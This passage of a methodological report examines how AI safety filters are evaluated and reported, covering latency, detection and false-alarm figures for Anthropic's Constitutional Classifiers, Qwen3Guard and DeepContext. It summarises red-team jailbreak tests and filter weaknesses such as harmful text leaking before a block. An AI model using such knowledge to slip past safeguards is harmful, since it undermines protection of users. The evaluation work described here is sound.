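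| Item | Evaluation guidance that covers it | Serving guidance that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement boundary | None | Internet-Drafts |
| Load | None | Internet-Drafts, MLPerf |
| Hardware and serving setup | Network (provider and known serving details) | Internet-Drafts, MLPerf |
| Model version | STREAM, Network, ISED, VERSIO-AI | MLPerf (same model for all entrants in its closed division) |
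| Repeats | STREAM, NIST draft, Network, VERSIO-AI | Internet-Drafts, MLPerf |
| Intervals | STREAM, NIST draft, Network, ISED | Internet-Drafts (when comparing systems) |
| False alarms | None | Internet-Draft on system profiles |
| Judge | STREAM, Network, ISED | None |

The evaluation guidance omits latency. A supplier could follow all of it and still write "adds 40 ms" without explaining where the measurement started or how busy the system was. The guidance also omits false alarms, because a test of dangerous abilities has no harmless prompts for a filter to block.

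Serving guidance is less one-sided. The Internet-Draft on methodology excludes accuracy, but its companion draft on system profiles includes false alarms and refusals of harmless requests. MLPerf sets a minimum accuracy for most tasks. Neither the drafts nor MLPerf gives much guidance on reporting who labeled the attacks or how often the judge was wrong.

The profiles draft comes closest to covering both halves of the supplier's claim, but it is one person's unfinished proposal. For now, the supplier has to combine documents, and could use the Internet-Drafts for latency and false alarms and STREAM's criteria on version, safeguards, runs and judges for detection. It would still have to add the threshold, the prevalence of harmful requests and the number of original attacks.

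### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to record what evaluators already do, and found when writing sample answers that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. This is a fair reply to small teams who may object that they lack the resources to report all this, if the supplier already knows the facts, such as the version, threshold, hardware and number of prompts.

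Other items require new work, some much more than others. Running the supplier's 150 prompts ten times each takes 1,500 requests, or one minute at 40 ms per request. If two people each label 500 responses at a minute per response, they spend almost 17 hours in total. ISED suggests that disclosure should be proportionate to the system's risk and likely impact. The Network leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should put first. A small supplier could sensibly disclose every fact it already knows, run the repeated requests, and have people label a smaller sample, which gives a wider interval.

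Reuel and colleagues raise a different concern about workload. They argue that checklists make teams enter the same information several times and that few teams have taken up this kind of documentation. They propose extracting the information automatically and accepting incomplete records. This saves work, but software can't extract a threshold or load level that nobody wrote down. Automatic extraction would work best if suppliers saved these settings with their test logs.

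A more serious objection is that details can help attackers. A list of the jailbreaks that got past a filter would give them ready-made attacks. Most items in the table don't carry this risk. Publishing that a filter missed two of 50 attacks doesn't reveal the wording of those two. Separate latency figures for allowed and blocked requests could help attackers guess how the filter works, but anyone with access to the service can already measure those delays.

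Companies may also want to protect trade secrets. Hardware and batch size can reveal what a service costs to run, and detailed prompts may have taken months to develop. A company can keep some of this private if it makes narrower claims. For example, if it doesn't disclose its hardware, it can report the delay customers experienced on its hosted service, but it can't claim that its method is faster than a competitor's.

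The objection that companies will fill in checklists without improving their experiments is partly right. OpenAI disclosed in its o3 report that its virology test asked the model to pick a single correct answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% on that version. When SecureBio used a harder version that required all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Disclosing the format did not make the easier test better at detecting the improvement, but it let Reed and colleagues identify a likely reason for the equal scores.

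STREAM replaces vague questions with specific ones to discourage empty answers. For example, it calls for the qualifications of the people who wrote the answer key rather than a general account of how the test was developed. The total score can still mislead because every criterion counts equally. A report that omits the model version can outscore one that omits two less important details. Readers should therefore check which items are missing as well as the total.

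Evidence that checklists improve reports is thin in this field. McCaslin and colleagues cite three precedents: the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials, preregistration in the social sciences (recording a study's plan before collecting data), and reproducibility checklists in machine learning, such as the one the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2019. They describe machine learning checklists as widely adopted, but give no measurements of how much any of these practices improved reports or the research behind them.

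Grading the same companies' reports before and after they adopt STREAM would help show whether the standard improves reporting, especially if the graders had not written it. An improvement might still have another cause, since Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed anyway. Comparing companies that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not would partly address this. A study would also have to check whether the tests themselves improved, for example by counting how many used enough prompts to support their conclusions.

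### Showing sensitive details to trusted reviewers

Companies can share details with some audiences without publishing them. Under STREAM, a company loses no credit for omitting sensitive information if it gives that information to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes that party's statement about it. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organizations, and the developers who have to fix the system.

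For the invented filter, the supplier could divide the information like this:

- The public report gives the versions, threshold, hardware, load, latency figures, counts for each type of attack, intervals and judge error rates. It describes how the supplier collected the attacks and includes a harmless or redacted example.
- A trusted reviewer also receives the full prompts, the verdict on each one, the raw timings and the labels, and can recalculate the results.
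- The developer of the protected model receives the attacks that got past the filter and obtained a harmful answer.

The reviewer should state which files they received, what they checked, and whether the supplier paid for the review. "An independent expert reviewed our evaluation" could mean that the expert recalculated every rate or just read a slide presentation.

Some test prompts should stay private even if they are harmless to publish, because developers may later train filters on them. ISED recommends holding back part of every test set and comparing results on the public and private parts. Suppose the supplier randomly divides 1,000 attacks into two equal groups and publishes one. A year later, a new filter catches 485 of the 500 public attacks but only 440 of the 500 private ones. A nine-point gap between randomly divided groups is very unlikely to arise by chance, so the developer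 probably trained or tuned the filter on the public attacks.

How much to hold back is still debated. ISED argues for a large share because developers can use published prompts to generate similar ones for training. The private group must also be large enough to give a useful result. If the supplier held back only ten of its 50 attacks and the filter caught all ten, the true miss rate on similar attacks could still be as high as 26%.

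## What do published reports on safety filters disclose and omit?

The supplier's claim is invented, but reports from established developers leave out some of the same information. Four reports from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to check against the items covered so far.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a filter built at Anthropic. The developers write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted topics, and have a language model generate training examples from it. They use these examples to train two classifiers. One reads the prompt, and the other scores the answer at every token and can stop it midway.

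Cunningham and colleagues describe its 2026 successor. In the final version, a probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes the Qwen team's two filters, one that writes a verdict and one that scores each token. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter from the company Highflame for detecting attacks spread over several messages. A small language model turns each message into a list of numbers, and a second network uses them to update a running memory of the conversation, so the filter doesn't have to reprocess earlier messages.

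| Filter | Cost or delay | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 23.7% extra compute | System refused over 95% of attacks, against 14% without the filter | 0.38 points more refusals |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 3.5% of the previous filter's compute | One serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attack queries | 0.05% of all traffic refused |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | Relative times only | Average score of 90.0 on English prompts | Included in the score |
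| DeepContext | 19 ms per message | 83% of 210 attacks | About 3.5% of 800 conversations, calculated from its precision |

### Which details the reports give

"Partly" in the next table means that a report gives the item for only some of its results, or leaves out a detail needed to interpret it.

| Item | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | Qwen3Guard | DeepContext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement boundary | Partly | Not found | Partly | Partly |
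| Load | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Number of timed requests | Partly | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Latency percentiles | Not found | Not found | Partly | Not found |
| Hardware | Not found | Not found | Not found | Partly |
| Model version | Partly | Partly | Stated | Partly |
| Repeats per test item | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Test-set sizes | Stated | Partly | Partly | Stated |
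| Confidence intervals | Stated | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Threshold | Stated | Partly | Stated | Not found |
| Judge or source of labels | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

The four reports describe their detection tests much better than their timing, though four selected reports can't show how common an omission is in the field. Some of their practices are worth copying. Sharma and colleagues tested the system with and without the filter. The Qwen team released its filters' weights and some of its test data. Albrethsen and colleagues tested competing language-model filters on both the full conversation and its last five turns, and used the better result in the main comparison.

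None of the four gives repeated results for the same test items. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), which compares its own filter with Qwen3Guard, reports the mean score and standard deviation for each variant over three training runs with different random seeds. The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between training runs, but not how much they would vary with different test prompts.

### Extra compute and extra delay

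The 23.7% overhead in the 2025 Anthropic report is an estimate of cost, not time. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, counted the tokens that the model and the classifiers would process, and multiplied them by Anthropic's API prices. An average exchange had 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens.

At the time, the protected model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The classifiers used Claude 3.5 Haiku, at $0.80 per million input tokens. The answer cost about 6.7 cents and the checks added 1.6 cents, an overhead of 23.8%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

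The percentage depends heavily on the traffic. The same calculation gives 9% for an exchange with 500 input and 500 output tokens. The published figure is a reasonable estimate for traffic with very long prompts, but too high for short conversations.

Readers also can't tell from compute overhead how much longer users wait. An input classifier uses the same compute whether it runs alongside the model or has to finish first, but it may add no delay in the first case and adds its full running time in the second. Sharma and colleagues list a short time to first token among their design goals but report no measurements of it.

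Cunningham and colleagues also report compute but not latency. A classifier that reads the request and answer together needed 150% as much compute as their version of the previous filter, a two-stage version needed 27.8%, and the final version needed 3.5%. They separate some of the causes of these differences. The two-stage version reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single classifier, but an updated classifier alone accounted for a factor of 3, so adding the first stage contributed a factor of about 1.8.

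The final filter uses much less compute, but some users may still wait noticeably longer. If the system holds back text during the second check, about 5.5% of exchanges have an extra delay. This delay would not show up in the median, but the P95 would fall just inside the delayed group.

The Qwen team reports only relative times for its speed comparison and doesn't name the hardware. The filter that writes verdicts received the whole answer again after every 32 new tokens, while the token-by-token filter read each token once. For a 1,024-token answer, the first filter would read 32 × (1 + 2 + ... + 32) = 16,896 answer tokens, 16.5 times as many as the second. A server with prefix caching could avoid most of this rereading, but the team doesn't say whether the test used it. The token-by-token design needs less computation for long answers, but its speed advantage may be much smaller than reported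 if the other filter runs on a well-optimized server.

### Cloud services compared with filters on an A100

DeepContext is the only one of the four with a headline delay in milliseconds. Albrethsen and colleagues compared its 19 ms average with those of nine other filters. Five ran on the same A100 graphics card, and the other four were cloud services.

| Filter | Where it ran | Average time per turn |
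|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | A100 | 4 ms |
| DeepContext | A100 | 19 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | A100 | 64 ms |
| Azure Prompt Shield | Provider's hardware | 77 ms |
| Google Model Armor | Provider's hardware | 81 ms |
| Granite Guardian (8 billion) | A100 | 125 ms |
| AWS Prompt Attack Guardrails | Provider's hardware | 235 ms |

According to the paper's hardware section, all the latency tests ran on the A100 machine, but for cloud services that machine could only have sent the requests. Albrethsen and colleagues disclose that the cloud figures include some network time but don't state how much. They consider it fair to include because customers can't use these services without a network. Including it is reasonable for a customer choosing a product, but the comparison then doesn't show that DeepContext's method is faster. If 58 of Azure's 77 ms were network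 time, Azure's filter would take 19 ms, the same as DeepContext's.

The comparison with Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian is stronger because they ran on the same chip and Albrethsen and colleagues served them with optimized software. DeepContext also took 19 ms on a T4, a much less powerful chip, and 474 ms without a graphics card. These timings are useful to customers with cheaper hardware.

All the figures are averages, reported without the number of requests or the load, so readers can't tell whether DeepContext would stay fast in a busy service or how long its slowest checks took.

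The text also contradicts the table, giving Granite Guardian's average as 1,430 ms, more than 11 times the table's 125 ms. *Safety Beyond the Interface*, cited earlier, gives a range of 4 to 1,430 ms for guard models, with the same end points as these figures. A supplier who quotes such a range should check it against the original measurements.

The figures for Prompt Guard 2 became harder to interpret when others repeated them. Prompt Guard 2 is part of a toolkit that Meta released to protect AI agents, presented in *LlamaFirewall* (2025). According to The Hacker News (2025), the toolkit also checks an agent's reasoning for signs that an attacker has changed its goal and scans the agent's code for security flaws.

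A Cloud Security Alliance article reports that Prompt Guard 2 has a detection rate of 97.5% at a 1% false alarm rate, and a latency of 19.3 ms on an A100. But the model has two versions, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, and the article doesn't make clear which one each number describes. Meta says the smaller version reduces latency by up to 75%, so if 19.3 ms is the smaller version's latency, the larger one could take about 77 ms. Yet Albrethsen and colleagues measured 4 ms for the larger version on the same type of chip. Differences in prompt length, batching or software could explain the gap, but the published summaries don't give enough detail to tell.

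### How much text appears before the filter acts

"Detection latency" in the Qwen report means how much text the model produces before the filter flags a problem. Human annotators marked the sentence where each of 813 answers first became unsafe. The filter's first flag fell in that sentence for 86.0% of the answers (95% interval: 83.4% to 88.2%). For 569 samples that also included the model's reasoning, the filter detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in 66.8% of cases (62.8% to 70.5%).

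At 20 ms per token, the model takes about 2.6 seconds to write 128 tokens. The user keeps receiving text during that time, so this adds no latency, but the user might see harmful material before the filter stops it. The Qwen team removed samples on which the annotators disagreed, so the filter might do worse on ambiguous answers.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether answers revealed harmful information before their system blocked them. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 attack attempts. For each answer stopped by the output classifier, they checked the text up to the point where it was flagged. In 117 cases, about 1.2% of all attempts (1.0% to 1.4%), that text already contained harmful information. A report that counted only blocked answers would have recorded these 117 answers as successes.

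A software fault caused a similar problem during the tests with human attackers. Users could receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, so one attack at first seemed to work on every question. Testing the classifier separately from the system that delivers the text would have missed the fault.

Albrethsen and colleagues measure detection delay in conversation turns. DeepContext took an average of 4.24 turns to detect an attack, and Qwen3Guard took 3.12. But Albrethsen and colleagues point out that Qwen3Guard's average looks better because it caught only 36% of attacks, probably the more obvious ones.

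The Qwen team also tested a system that deletes unsafe text and tries again. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens (about 1.4 seconds at 20 ms per token), or 101 tokens (about 2 seconds) when the model reasoned before answering. The measured safety rate again depended on the judge. When the model did not reason first, one judge rated 85.7% of the system's responses safe (14.3% unsafe) and another rated 95.7% safe (4.3% unsafe).

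### Headline figures from different systems

Sharma and colleagues tested three versions of their filter, and the figures in the abstract come from two of them.

| Version | Main test | Effect on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | An estimated 4,720 hours of human attacks | Refused about 44% |
| Improved version for the same topics | Replay of a sample of those attacks | Refused about 1.74% |
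| Improved version for chemical weapons | Automated attacks, including 5,681 held out from training | Refused 0.38 points more than without the filter |

In thousands of hours of human attacks on the prototype, no attacker found a method that got detailed answers to all ten target questions. The improved filters, which increased refusals by only 0.38 points, did not face these attacks live. They had lower attack success rates on replayed attacks, but, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, the attackers had not adapted to them. Their abstract distinguishes the "early" system from the "enhanced" classifiers, although a hurried reader could easily attribute both results to one system.

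The 0.38 points correspond to 19 of 5,000 conversations, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.24% to 0.59%. On 1,000 chemistry conversations, the filter blocked an extra 3.4% (2.4% to 4.7%). On difficult chemistry questions from a scientific benchmark, the false alarm rate was 26.05%. Reporting these results separately was good practice, because a chemistry company would have a much higher false alarm rate than the overall one.

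Cunningham and colleagues compare their final filter's refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier rate of 0.38%, but the two figures come from different topics, protected models and traffic. Their own version of the previous filter refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the final filter's rate was about a third lower in this closer comparison. Two intermediate versions had even lower rates, 0.038% and 0.036%. The report doesn't give the number of production requests behind these rates, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals for them.

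The refusal rate includes requests that the filter was right to block, so it gives only an approximate upper limit on the false alarm rate. If the filter refused 0.05% of all traffic, it wrongly refused at most about 0.05% of harmless requests.

### Intervals for the published counts

Cunningham and colleagues tested security by paying people to attack each version of the filter. They counted an attack method as a serious vulnerability if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The Clopper-Pearson intervals below treat the queries as independent.

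| Version | Vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous filter | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Single classifier for request and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage filter | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final filter | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The final version had the lowest rate, but the evidence that it is safer than the previous filter is weak (p = 0.30). Even combining the three newer versions gives p = 0.09. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each attacker sent many related queries.

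Conditions also changed between tests. The filters protected different models, and Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions. They also gave later attackers sample questions and scoring guides, and offered larger rewards, which probably made the tests harder for the newer filters. The large saving in compute is well supported. The tests show no sign that it weakened security, but they were too small to rule out some loss of security.

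The 2025 filter refused 95% of 5,681 held-out attacks, all of which targeted the same ten questions. If the attacks were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.6 points either way. If results for attacks on the same question had a correlation of just 0.05, the test would be only as precise as one with about 190 independent attacks, and the margin would be about 3 points. The filter would still be far better than the unprotected model, which refused 14%.

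Albrethsen and colleagues report detection rates and precision but not false alarm rates, which readers can estimate from the totals of 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations. DeepContext caught about 174 attacks with a precision of 86%, so it flagged 174 / 0.86 ≈ 202 conversations, including about 28 of the 800 harmless ones.

| Filter | Attacks caught | Detection rate, with interval | False alarms | False alarm rate, with interval |
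|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 174 | 83% (77% to 87%) | 28 | 3.5% (2.4% to 5.0%) |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 126 | 60% (53% to 66%) | 40 | 5.0% (3.7% to 6.7%) |
| Granite Guardian | 120 | 57% (50% to 64%) | 25 | 3.1% (2.1% to 4.6%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 76 | 36% (30% to 43%) | 14 | 1.8% (1.0% to 2.9%) |

The paper doesn't give the thresholds, so its comparison of DeepContext with Qwen3Guard is hard to interpret. Qwen3Guard had about half as many false alarms as DeepContext and might have caught more attacks at a lower threshold. The comparison with Granite Guardian is fairer because its false alarm rate was close to DeepContext's. DeepContext caught many more attacks than Granite Guardian, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

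DeepContext's training data may explain part of its advantage. A third of the test attacks came from two collections that also supplied some of its training examples, although Albrethsen and colleagues excluded the exact test conversations from training. Even if DeepContext caught all 70 of those attacks, it must have caught about 104 of the other 140, or 74%. The paper doesn't report results by source, so readers can't tell whether the other filters did better or worse on those 140.

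The reported precision of 86% also depends on about one in five test conversations being an attack. If only one in 1,000 were an attack, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a precision of about 2%.

### Choosing a different threshold for each test

The Qwen report's headline results are F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}$$

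The verdict "controversial" can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). For each test set, the Qwen team used whichever mode scored higher. The largest version of the filter that writes verdicts averaged 90.0 out of 100 on English prompts this way. It averaged 86.2 in strict mode alone and 86.3 in loose mode alone, both slightly below PolyGuard, a competitor, at 87.0.

There is a reasonable argument for using two modes, since the test sets define harm differently and customers with a clear policy can choose the mode that suits it. But the competing filters' scores didn't benefit from such a choice, and a customer with mixed traffic can't change modes for each prompt after seeing the correct answer. The Qwen team explains its method below the table and publishes both sets of scores, so others can check the effect. The filter leads on English answers even without switching modes,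 averaging 83.6 in strict mode alone, compared with 79.9 for the best competitor.

F1 scores can also make a poor filter look good if most test prompts are harmful. The Qwen team's set of politically sensitive Chinese prompts contains 862 harmful prompts out of 1,412. A filter that blocked every prompt would have a precision of 61%, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 score of 75.8. That is higher than every competitor's score on this set and the loose-mode scores of all three sizes of the Qwen filter that writes verdicts. In strict mode, that Qwen filter scored higher, at 84.3 to 88.6, but its developers also chose the safety policy and built the test set.
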